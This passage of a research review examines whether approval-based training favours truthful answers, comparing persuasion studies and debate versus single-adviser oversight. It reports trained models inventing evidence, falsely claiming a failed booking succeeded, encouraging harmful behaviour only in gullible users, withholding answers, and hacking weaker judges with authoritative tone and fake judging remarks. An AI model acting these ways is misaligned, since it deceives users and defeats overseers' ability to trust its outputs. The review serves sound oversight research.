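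When Claude argued for the right answer, quiz takers chose it 88.6% of the time, compared with 45.7% when Claude argued for a wrong answer, a truth advantage of 43 points. For human persuaders the rates were 85.1% and 35.4%, an advantage of 50 points. Claude was more persuasive than people in both cases, but by a wider margin when arguing for a wrong answer. The odds ratio between right and wrong answers was also slightly smaller for Claude (9.3, compared with 10.5). This goes against Roger's expectation that the gap in log odds widens as advisers become more persuasive, although he was thinking of one adviser under stronger selection, not two different advisers.

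Most of this advantage existed before anyone argued. People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time, so the truth already led by 40 points (70.2% against 29.8%). Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude told the truth and fell to 55.1% when it lied. Whether its arguments favoured truth or falsehood depends on how one measures the change:

| Measure | Claude argues for the truth | Claude argues for the falsehood | Result |
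|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that agree with Claude | 88.6% | 45.7% | Truth leads by 43 points |
| Change in accuracy | +12.2 points | −15.1 points | Falsehood leads by 3 points |
| Odds of a right answer | Multiplied by 2.0 | Divided by 1.9 | About even |
| Net share of available people persuaded | 41% | 22% | Truth leads by 19 points |

The last row adjusts for how many people each side could still persuade. Without Claude, only 29.8% of answers would have been wrong, and 70.2% would have been right. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for falsehood. The 3-point difference in the second row could easily be chance (p = 0.15), and human persuaders changed accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction.

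The first row matters most for training, because the reward depends on the rater's verdict and not on what the rater thought beforehand. But that row applies only to questions on which people already know a fair amount. If people were right half the time on their own, and arguments changed the odds by the same factors as in the third row, about 66.5% would accept the truth and 65.8% would accept the falsehood, so the advantage would almost disappear.

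The factors may well differ on harder questions. When Liu, Salvi and colleagues left out the 12 questions that more than 90% of people answered correctly on their own, truthful arguments from Claude raised accuracy by 15.3 points and deceptive ones lowered it by 10.9. On the remaining questions, the truthful arguments themselves seem to have been slightly more persuasive than the deceptive ones.

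The advantage also varied between types of question. On trivia and illusions, people followed Claude 94.0% of the time when it was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, a gap of 54 points. If a third of the questions were forecasts, the overall figures imply that the gap on forecasts was only about 21 points. Nobody knew the outcomes yet, though, so the researchers counted a forecast as truthful if it followed the trend of the previous two weeks. The trend turned out to be right for 14 of the 18 questions.

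Two ways of measuring approval can give opposite results. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* found that models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, but that arguments against their beliefs received higher ratings in direct comparisons of quality. The questions were subjective, so neither result concerns correctness. Still, which arguments a developer favoured would depend on whether they rewarded persuasion or apparent quality.

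### Judges who know little about the subject

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose subjects that most people know little about. One question was whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or supported exploratory research. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to choose exploratory research, the wrong answer. The experiments collected 507 human judgments, one per person. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of the debates and also served as the lone consultant.

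Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while accuracy with a consultant stayed about the same, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. With 507 judgments spread over five experiments, the 9-point difference between the two final scores could also be due to chance. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

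The effect of debate also depended on the judge. Among language model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.068).

Results from some of the panels in these experiments suggest that falsehood can have the advantage. When similar judges discussed a case, those in the minority switched answers more often if they had been right than if they had been wrong, even when the judges who were right had reported more confidence. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, which fits the earlier point that pooling raters amplifies the errors they share.

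### Comparing the experiments

If a lone adviser argues for the truth half the time, the truth advantage equals twice the judges' accuracy minus one. For a debate, the same formula gives the share of debates that the truth wins minus the share that it loses. This allows a rough comparison, in percentage points:

| Experiment | Evidence for the judge | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Arguments only | −2.5 | 15 |
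| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, COVID-19 | Arguments that cite reliable and unreliable sources | 21 | 40 |
| Liu, Salvi and colleagues, Claude | Arguments and the quiz taker's own knowledge | 43 | |
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | Verified quotations from a hidden story | 48 | 68 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Verified quotations from a hidden story | 61 | 56 |

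The truth advantage was largest where software checked the quotations and smallest where judges had to rely on the debaters' claims alone. Advocates of debate would expect this, since refuting a lie requires evidence that the liar cannot fake. But the experiments differ in other ways. Michael and colleagues' judges were mostly experienced debaters, and GPT-4 lied so poorly that these judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

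The order in the table also depends on whether the advantage is measured by the final verdicts or by the rise in accuracy. Carro and colleagues' debates have the smallest advantage in the table, but they raised accuracy by 16 points, more than twice as much as the COVID-19 debates, whose judges started out much more accurate. The rise in accuracy is the measure to use for judging whether debate corrects people, but predicting which answers training will reward requires the final verdicts.

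### The missing measurement

All these figures are averages over many questions. To predict what a system trained on approval will learn to say, researchers would need to measure truth's advantage on each question, with equally able advocates for the true and the false answer. Distinguishing a 10-point lead for the false answer from no lead on a single question would take about 180 verdicts on each answer. The COVID-19 experiment had 448 consultancy sessions for 121 claims, or fewer than four per claim.

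Estimating how widely the advantage varies takes far fewer judgments than measuring it precisely on every question. In the quiz experiment, 354 people each answered ten questions with Claude from a pool of 54, which gives about 66 answers per question, roughly half of them after a truthful argument. If the true advantage were the same on every question, the measured values would still have a standard deviation of about 10 points by chance, compared with about 22 points if it varied as much as in the 60–40 example. Researchers could tell these apart fairly easily with 54 questions, so the data for a first estimate already exist.

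Even this estimate would probably overstate the truth's advantage, because these experiments gave the adviser only one wrong answer to defend on each question, while a system that writes its own answers can choose from many. Even if the truth beats the falsehood the researchers chose by 30 points, another falsehood may still beat the truth.

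## How optimization shifts the questions and answers that raters judge

Training on approval can also shrink the truth advantage by changing what raters have to judge. Suppose a customer asks whether an investment fund has beaten the market after fees, and it hasn't. A system trained on approval can change the form of its answer and overwhelm the customer with thirty statistics. It can change its claims and say only that the fund has had some strong years. Or it can change the question by replying that what matters is whether the fund suits the customer's goals.

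Much training uses a fixed list of prompts. The form and claims of an answer can change, and the answer can reinterpret its prompt without saying so, but the next prompt stays the same. A system can learn to influence what a user asks next only if developers train it on conversations in which the user replies. For training to affect which questions people bring to the system in the first place, developers also have to retrain it on data from its users.

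### More claims, less time for each

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiment on the form of persuasive answers. The participants were 76,977 UK adults, most of whom talked to one of 19 language models that argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Another language model then checked the factual claims, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

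In one part of the study, the researchers applied best-of-n to persuasion. They trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would move the listener's opinion, then had two open models draft at least 12 replies at every turn and send the one with the highest prediction. This moved opinions 2.3 points further on a 100-point scale. The models also made about one more checkable claim per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. When the researchers instead trained the same models to imitate conversations that had persuaded people, accuracy rose by 4.9 points and persuasion hardly changed.

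Instructions made a bigger difference than selection. Arguing with facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies. With this instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training produced 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with study-wide averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. Accurate claims roughly tripled, from 4.7 to 15.5 per conversation, while inaccurate claims rose sevenfold, from 0.9 to 6.6. In a conversation of average length, nine minutes, 22 claims leave a reader about 24 seconds for each, including reading time.

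The persuasion doesn't seem to have come from the false claims. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across the study, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford takes this as good news for human reason, since people responded more to evidence than to psychological tricks. He expects people to stop trusting models that sacrifice accuracy.

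The result is less reassuring as a guide to training. If the reward rises with the number of claims and false ones aren't penalized, training would encourage a system to add false claims when it runs out of true ones. But if false claims persuade no better than true ones, developers should be able to penalize them without losing much approval. The study leaves open whether a system would choose the wrong answer to win approval, because the models had to defend assigned positions on matters of opinion.

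### Bolder claims and missing answers

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied an assistant in a simulated shop. The title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. Customers wanted a product with a certain feature, such as 5G support, but could see only the prices. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product and compared a small model's claims before and after RLHF aimed at customers' immediate satisfaction:

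| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was there, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before RLHF, the assistant was 76 percentage points more likely to claim the feature when the product had it than when the product lacked it. After RLHF, the difference was 30 points. The model's answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggest that it could still identify the truth about the products but reported it less faithfully. RLHF also increased paltering, or misleading people with true statements, as in the answer about the fund's strong years.

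In this shop, training made the assistant more definite. When it had no information, it admitted this 62% of the time before RLHF and 10% afterwards. Other rewards could favour the opposite. The truth advantage takes no account of replies that commit to no answer. Take the judge who approves 70% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones. A system that commits to an answer and is right with probability a can expect an approval rate of

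0.60 + 0.10a

Suppose a judge approves 70% of specific answers that are true and 60% of those that are false. If the judge also approves 66% of vague replies, a vague reply earns more approval than a specific one whenever the system is less than 60% likely to be right. At 71%, vague replies earn more approval even if the system is always right. The judge still favors true answers by ten points, but the system no longer gives the specific answers to which that preference applies.

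In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) report training that had this effect. They gave a model with 8 billion parameters yes-or-no legal questions and told it to end each reply with its answer. The reward was a formula that counted citations, legal jargon and words, and ignored correctness. On 320 new questions, the model's share of correct answers fell from 50% to 7%, almost entirely because it gave a recognizable answer to only 11% of the questions, down from 90%. When it did answer, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training, but the 66% is based on only about 35 answers.

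Sahoo and Shenk prove that never committing is optimal under such a reward if nothing penalizes it. But if an essay scores the same with or without "Answer: Yes" at the end, leaving out the line gains nothing, and the proof shows a strict loss only for systems that sometimes give short answers. The answer line may instead be missing because the length limit cut it off. Replies could have at most 256 tokens, the formula kept rewarding length beyond that, and the average reply reached 250 tokens in the second half of training. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge this possibility and suggest testing the trained model with a higher limit.

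A formula that counts words also doesn't penalize an essay for lacking an answer, but a client who asked a yes-or-no question would probably object. The experiment therefore shows that training can reward leaving out the answer when the judge doesn't check for one. With human raters, the greater danger is replies that seem to answer the question but make no claim that could later be found wrong.

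### A prosecutor trained to change a juror's mind

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models on persuasion alone and counted what they invented. The cases came from the 1674 to 1913 records of the Old Bailey, London's Central Criminal Court. One language model played the prosecutor and received a list of the evidence. Another played the juror and could not see the list. Over three rounds, the prosecutor presented arguments and the juror reported the probability that the defendant was guilty.

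The reward was the juror's final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. A neutral juror started at 50% and a stubborn one at 10%. The researchers trained prosecutors with 4 and 8 billion parameters for 100 steps on 1,121 cases and tested them on another 100. In a separate role, the juror's model also compared each prosecutor's arguments with the evidence and listed any claims the prosecutor had made up.

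Against the stubborn juror, training increased the smaller prosecutor's average effect from 49 points to 86, and the larger one's from 37 to 86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In one case, about a bag of clothes stolen from a sailor, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note that was not in the evidence and a surveillance video from a pub, although video did not exist at the time. The prosecutor had been instructed to be honest about what it presented.

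The juror's average estimate of the probability of guilt rose by 86 percentage points, from 10% to 96%. The prosecutor argued for conviction in every case, whether or not the defendant was guilty. If one defendant in ten were innocent, the juror would give the innocent defendants an average probability of guilt of at least 60%, even if it were certain that all the others were guilty. This leaves little room for the verdicts to depend on the truth.

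Scepticism made the fabrication worse. After training, the smaller prosecutor invented something in 73% of games against the neutral juror and in nearly all games against the stubborn one. The stubborn juror was told to demand decisive, corroborated proof, and the easiest way for a prosecutor with a weak case to supply that is to make it up. A rater who sets a high standard but can't check the evidence may encourage bigger lies.

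The setup exaggerates this danger because the juror was also told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. Real raters would presumably doubt evidence such as surveillance video from the nineteenth century. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that simulated jurors may not respond as people do. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, where the listeners were people with knowledge of their own, invented facts did not increase persuasion.

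After training, the prosecutor models also made up substantially more claims in roles outside the training data, as a seller who wanted a buyer to view a house and as a nutritionist advising a patient. The larger model made up more than twice as many as before. This weakens the optimists' point that a system has to invent a new falsehood for every question, since the models seem to have learned to make up claims in general.

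Honest methods also swayed the juror. Wei and colleagues analysed the use of 42 strategies in 8,800 games, adjusting for the case and the prosecutor's instructions. The strategies most strongly associated with larger changes of mind included misrepresentation, false information and telling the juror what to believe, but also logical appeals and anchoring (offering an early figure or fact as a point of reference). They class 31 of the strategies as legitimate, but these include time pressure and playing on confirmation bias, so a legitimate strategy isn't always informative. The reward did not distinguish between a sound argument and an invented witness, so training could reinforce whichever the model found more easily.

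Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate. When the researchers later asked the models whether their invented claims were true, trained models accepted more of the claims than untrained models did. They made more mistakes when they answered in the prosecutor's role. Yet training a model to recognize fabrications almost perfectly did little to reduce its use of dishonest strategies.

### Changing the question

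A system can change the question a rater judges even within a single answer. One strategy in the Old Bailey games was to misstate the rules for deciding a case. In the case of the sailor's bag, the prosecutor claimed that a written confession was legally enough to convict. This replaces the question of whether the prosecution has proved guilt with the easier one of whether a confession exists. Developers don't prevent this by keeping the prompts the same, because the answer itself changes what the rater judges.

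In conversation, a system can also avoid a question by steering the user elsewhere. Suppose that on a question with checkable facts, a user approves 80% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, and that on a vaguer question about the same topic the user approves 70% of answers whatever they contain. If the system is right with probability a, it earns more approval by changing the subject whenever

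0.40 + 0.40a < 0.70

which means whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right. Users would lose their answers on just the questions that the system finds hard. Their judgment would be no worse on either kind of question, yet the average truth advantage would fall from 40 points towards zero as more conversations moved to the vague one.

The closest experiment is by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small model on feedback from users simulated by language models. In one setting, users asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking software returned an error that the users could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the problem. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to continue as if it had not yet tried, or to talk the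 user out of the trip, in one case by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

In another setting, a simulated therapy chat, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in users who would reward it for doing so, and gave the others appropriate advice. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, it identified them from hints in their background information that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. This undermines the optimists' hope that a system won't be able to identify where dishonesty is rewarded. However, the researchers had written the hints into the background information, and such users may be harder to identify in real life.

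It is still unsettled whether training would change the questions that people bring to a system. People may return to a system for the topics on which its answers pleased them. If developers then retrain on those conversations, the training data will contain more questions whose answers nobody can easily check, and the system will get better at pleasing people on them. No experiment seems to have followed this process in real users. A reward given within each conversation offers no direct incentive to change what people ask later, so any such change would come from users' habits and developers' choice of data.

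### Whether developers can slow the drift

Optimists can reply that developers don't have to let answers drift so far. Developers can keep the system close to the starting model, collect new ratings as its answers change, or penalize fabrication.

Staying close does work if the distance is small enough. If K is the KL divergence between the new model's whole answers and the old one's, Pinsker's inequality says that the share of answers of any given type can change by at most

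√(K/2)

With K = 0.02, neither fabricated answers nor vague ones can become more than ten percentage points more common. But correct answers can't either.

A small reported distance can also be misleading. In the legal experiment, accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% early in training, while the logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01. If that figure described whole answers, the inequality would allow a fall of only about six points. Chance may explain some of the larger fall, but the figure is probably an average per token. Over a 200-token reply, the last logged value of 0.00725 would add up to about 1.5, roughly the distance produced by choosing the best of ten drafts. Both this experiment and the Old Bailey one included a light KL penalty, but it did not prevent the changes.

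Collecting new ratings can correct a reward model that has never seen the new kinds of answer, but it doesn't help when the raters themselves misjudge those answers. Williams and colleagues collected feedback on the latest version of their model in every round of training, and harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. In the Old Bailey games, the juror's belief was the reward, so there was no separate reward model to go out of date.

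Asking for ratings after people have seen the consequences of an answer might help more than collecting newer ratings. A traveller who rates an assistant just after booking may be satisfied, but will have a different opinion after discovering a booking error at the airport. Stafford expects people to learn to distrust unreliable models, but that also depends on their finding out about the errors, and for many factual questions no later event reveals them.

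Penalties for fabrication have the best experimental support. Wei and colleagues told the prosecutor which strategies were permitted and which 11 were forbidden, and deducted 0.3 from its reward for each forbidden strategy that an automatic auditor found in a game. After 200 training steps, use of forbidden strategies had fallen by 57% for the smaller prosecutor and 55% for the larger. The reductions were 72% and 61% when the researchers first trained the prosecutors on honest examples from a stronger model. Instructions and examples without a penalty helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued.

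The penalty also made the prosecutors less persuasive. Without the honest examples, training increased their effect on the juror by 27% and 26%, compared with 76% and 132% under the original reward and somewhat different instructions. Most of the improvement in honesty came from less coercion, and false or distorted evidence was harder to remove. One reason may be that the auditor deducted points once per strategy, not once per claim, so a prosecutor who had already invented one witness could invent five more without losing more points.

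Unlike most raters, the auditor could compare every claim with the complete evidence. Developers could give a checker similar access for questions about a fund's past returns, but often not for the questions on which people most need help. More superficial automatic checks may achieve little. In the legal experiment, the researchers extracted 12 case names from one set of the trained model's replies. All 12 passed a test of whether they looked like real citations, and only a search of a case database could show which cases exist.

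A penalty for falsehood can also make vague replies more attractive. Suppose the judge again approves 70% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones, and a checker catches 80% of the incorrect answers and deducts 0.3 from the reward for each. A correct answer then earns 0.70 on average and an incorrect one 0.36, so the reward advantage of correct answers grows from 10 points to 34. If vague replies earn 0.55, the system now maximizes its reward by committing to an answer only when it is more than 56% likely to be right. Without the penalty, it would always commit. This change is arguably an improvement, because a good adviser declines to guess. But if vague replies earn 0.71, the system will never commit, with or without the penalty.

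Developers would therefore have to penalize evasion as well. Sahoo and Shenk propose a deduction for replies without an answer, a rule that the answer comes first, and a lower limit on the reward for length. Such rules can catch a missing answer, but subtler evasions are harder to detect. Williams and colleagues used language models to remove problematic conversations from the training data, which reduced harmful behaviour in some settings but led to more subtle manipulation in others. Telling a customer that a fund has had some strong years would avoid the penalties for both falsehood and evasion, because the answer is definite and contains nothing false.

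## Single answers and debates optimized against the same judge

A rival could expose the answer that mentions only the fund's strong years by listing its weak ones. Advocates of debate expect rivals to keep exposing such answers no matter how hard developers train the system that gives them. To test that, researchers have to optimize a lone adviser and a pair of debaters equally hard against the same judge, then check which setup leaves truth with the larger advantage.

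### Selecting the most persuasive arguments

Khan and colleagues made this comparison with science fiction stories from QuALITY that the judge could not read. The models that argued had read the story, and software marked which of their quotations came from it. Consultancies and debates both lasted three rounds and gave the judge at most 900 words. The model that picked the most persuasive of up to 16 drafts had not read the story either, so its choice did not depend on which answer was right.

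Selecting for persuasiveness made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate with lone advisers. In a tournament between 20 debaters built from four language models, the more persuasive debaters benefited more from having the correct answer to defend, and judges were more accurate when two strong debaters argued than when two weak ones did. Among lone advisers, selection mostly helped those who defended wrong answers. With the strongest arguments, model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 54% of the time after hearing a lone adviser. Without any help, they were right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing.

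Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for correct answers, so that selection mainly improves their case for wrong ones. But part of the fall in accuracy comes from assigning the wrong answer half the time. If a judge accepts a share W of all assigned answers, and W is above one half, the judge's accuracy can be at most

1.5 − W

even if every answer the judge rejects is false. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from 2024, Julian Michael says that the model judge in this experiment believed the lone adviser about 90% of the time. Its accuracy could therefore not have exceeded 60%. Debate has no such ceiling, because the judge has to reject one side every time.

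The low figure is still a problem for training. A judge who accepts 90% of answers and is right 54% of the time must approve about 94% of correct answers and 86% of incorrect ones. A system trained on this judge's approval would raise its approval rate by only eight percentage points by being right. In the debates, the correct side won 52 percentage points more often than the incorrect side.

The researchers then showed the strongest arguments to human judges. They trained 30 recruits, kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and explained their verdicts well, and collected 953 judgments in the final test. These judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies with a single adviser, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the two answers. Debate therefore cut the error rate by nearly half compared with consultancy. Letting judges ask questions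 during debates made no difference to their accuracy.

Human judges also knew fairly well when to trust a debate. They were at least 75% confident in their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. When judges went wrong after a debate, it was usually because the correct side had chosen poor quotations. After a consultancy, it was usually because they had failed to get the important quotations out of an adviser who was defending the wrong answer.

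However, people saw only the most persuasive models, so the human results show a gap at one level of selection but not whether the gap grows with more selection. Khan and colleagues add that a liar could have invented a different story if software had not checked the quotations. Training that encourages honesty may also have made their models poor liars. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was having read the story, whereas future systems may also reason better than their judges.

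### Trained debaters and a tougher judge

Selection can only choose among arguments a model already writes. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) instead trained a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using the same kind of hidden story. The model wrote two versions of a speech, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the model's side. One copy of the model learned by debating itself and another by arguing alone.

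They also tried to make the judge less gullible. Before any training, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with lone advisers 72% of the time, although only half of them were right. The researchers fine-tuned it on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies, which made it more accurate and better calibrated.

Both kinds of training made the models more persuasive. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the lone adviser's rate of persuading the judge rose from 36% to 50%. On 433 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points as the debaters improved, but did not change noticeably as the lone advisers improved. The result for lone advisers is better than the decline that Khan and colleagues found. The tougher judge is a likely reason, though the training was also fairly brief.

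Arnesen and colleagues then separated several things that happen at once in a debate. They compared four conditions, averaging over models at different stages of training:

| Condition | What the judge hears | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One adviser, for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | An adviser for each answer, in separate sessions | 72% |
| Double consultancy | An adviser for each answer, side by side | 75% |
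| Debate | A debater for each answer, with replies | 77% |

Separate sessions help even if the judge sees nothing wrong with the false argument, as long as it is slightly less convincing than the true one. Suppose the judge is 85% confident in the right answer after hearing the case for it, and 70% confident in the wrong answer after hearing the case for that. A judge who rules on each case alone approves both. Combining the two ratings, as the researchers did in the ensembled condition, favours the right answer.

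Debate adds only two of the nine points between the first condition and the last. These two points may not come from the replies, because the debaters had trained against a rival and the advisers in the other three conditions had not. Single-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, were as accurate as two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that either their debaters refuted badly or the judge made little use of the refutations.

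This result fits poorly with Irving and colleagues' argument for debate, which depends on lies being easy to refute. In this experiment the judge gained most from hearing the case for the other answer, whether or not anyone responded to it. A model with 8 billion parameters may be too weak to find the flaw in an opponent's argument. If so, stronger debaters should widen the gap between double consultancy and debate, and researchers can test this prediction.

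Training against a rival seemed to affect what the models learned. By the end of training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as at the start. The lone advisers quoted 70% fewer, although that figure varied so much that it is barely significant, and 98% of the quotations in their second speech repeated the first. The researchers also showed the arguments to GPT-4o, a judge that neither model had trained against. The correlation between success with the original judge and success with GPT-4o was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for lone advisers, which suggests that the advisers had partly learned what worked on one particular judge.

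### Debates without a hidden text

In all these experiments, the debaters had read something that the judge had not. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* extends the comparison to nine sets of questions, most of which had no hidden text. They included mathematics, logic, general knowledge and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged.

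Debate beat a lone adviser with an assigned answer on every set of questions. When a text was hidden from the judge, debate also beat the judge answering alone, which is a harder test, for every judge except the weakest. On text questions with no hidden text, the weakest judge did better alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. Of the two judges in between, one improved significantly with debate (p = 0.037) and the other did not (p = 0.1). Much of debate's success in the earlier experiments may therefore have come from bringing out evidence, which a judge who already has it doesn't need.

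Selection also had less effect in this study. When debaters chose the best of four drafts, they won more often, but the judge's accuracy did not improve significantly. Extra rounds of argument did not help either. The researchers use selection as a rough substitute for training, so they call both results mildly negative signs for debate as a training method. Five debaters of different strengths all did better when arguing for the correct answer. But on questions without a hidden text, this advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's skill, whereas it did in the study by Khan and colleagues.

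These advisers defended assigned answers, as in other consultancies. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports experiments with human judges, mentions a proposal to measure instead how much an arrangement rewards telling the truth over deceiving. The nine-task study comes closer to this in the sessions where the assigned answer was the one Gemini 1.5 Pro would have chosen. On text questions without a hidden text, Gemini chose correctly 84% of the time.

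Judges believed the lone adviser about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. A judge who always believed it would be right 84% of the time, but would have no truth advantage and would provide no training signal for correcting the other 16%. In debates, judges accepted the model's correct choices slightly less often and its wrong ones much less often. If a debate judge accepted 90% of correct choices and 60% of wrong ones (invented figures), that judge would be right 82% of the time (0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.4). This is two points lower than the judge who always believed the adviser, but the truth advantage would be 30 points instead of zero. Judge accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to whether single answers or debates would train a better system.

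### Training against a weaker judge

Developers care most about whether the trained system itself gives more correct answers. Michael complains in his talk that debate research had mostly shown better judging, when the aim is a more accurate model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) measured the trained model's accuracy directly. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model replaces the human rater.

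They used mathematics problems roughly as hard as those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The model in training belonged to the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below this level and soon overtook the judge. Except in one comparison run, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

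In single-answer training, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. The judge gave eight separate verdicts, and the reward was the share in the model's favour. In debate training, a critic first read the solution and wrote a short critique, which the judge saw before deciding. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, its author earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model learned both roles. (The researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, because without a limit the critic soon won almost every time.)

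Single-answer training at first made the model better at mathematics. Its accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while its reward kept rising. The solutions increasingly relied on an authoritative tone, unjustified shortcuts and remarks written to look like part of the judging process. The judge also became more superficial, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

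To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It is closely related to the truth advantage. If a is the share of correct answers and A the share that the judge approves, then

coefficient = (p_t − p_f) × √(a(1 − a) / (A(1 − A)))

When 70% of answers are correct and the judge approves 70%, the coefficient equals the truth advantage. If approval rises to 90% while correctness stays at 70%, the coefficient becomes about 1.5 times the truth advantage. If the coefficient also fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the truth advantage would have fallen from 50 points to about 20. Under single-answer training, the coefficient fell steadily as approval rose, so the truth advantage probably shrank faster than the coefficient did.

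The judge's reliability stayed stable for much longer with a critic. The model's accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there instead of declining. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between single-answer training and training on the true answers. The critic learned to point out steps that the solution had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, which occasionally won it a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority.

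In the single-answer run, training against a judge weaker than the model still produced more than half the improvement that training on true answers did, if it stopped at the right moment. But finding that moment requires known answers, and developers who had those would not need the judge. Kenton and colleagues therefore think it matters more that accuracy held up in the debate run than that it peaked two points higher.

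The evidence that debate had the higher peak is also weaker than it looks. The researchers put the probability at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. They pooled three single-answer runs and four debate runs, which differed in word limits and instructions, and made only one run with true answers.

The pressure was also unequal because, at any given step, the debating model had received less optimization than the model trained alone. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. Slower learning alone might delay judge hacking. It would not obviously raise the peak, which counts against it as the full explanation, but a single-answer run at the same low learning rate would be a better test.

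The researchers checked whether the debaters were still improving by matching earlier versions of each player against later ones. The player that writes solutions seems to have stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, and the critic at around 25%. Accuracy may have stayed steady afterwards because the critic had removed the reward for hacking the judge, or only because both players had stopped learning much.

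### When the judge gets weaker still

For people to judge systems far more capable than themselves, debate has to work with a judge who could not solve the problem alone. Kenton and colleagues approximated this by stopping the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words. They also tried a longer debate, in which the solution's author could answer the critique.

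The model trained alone hacked the weak judge faster than the standard one. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the weak judge's reliability, and adding a rebuttal after the critique slowed it more. The model's accuracy was also lowest when it trained alone and highest with both the critique and the rebuttal. With the rebuttal, the weak judge was nearly as accurate as the standard judge had been with a critique alone. The rebuttal had made no difference with the standard judge, presumably because the critique alone kept that judge reliable.

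Advocates of debate would hope for this result, since the longer debate made up for some of the judge's weakness. But in the two-turn version, the critic often bluffed, for example by making up quotations from the solution, and the judge easily believed it. In the longer version, the solution's author responded with emphatic and accusing language. The verdicts still improved, and Kenton and colleagues do not claim to know why. A rebuttal may let the judge discount bluffs about correct solutions, which in the earlier rebuttal model would lower f, the rate at which the judge believes false objections.

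### Why comparing two answers failed

Kenton and colleagues also tried a method much closer to ordinary RLHF. They showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred. They hoped the judge would spot an error more easily when it saw a correct solution beside the incorrect one, but the model learned to exploit the judge even faster than in single-answer training.

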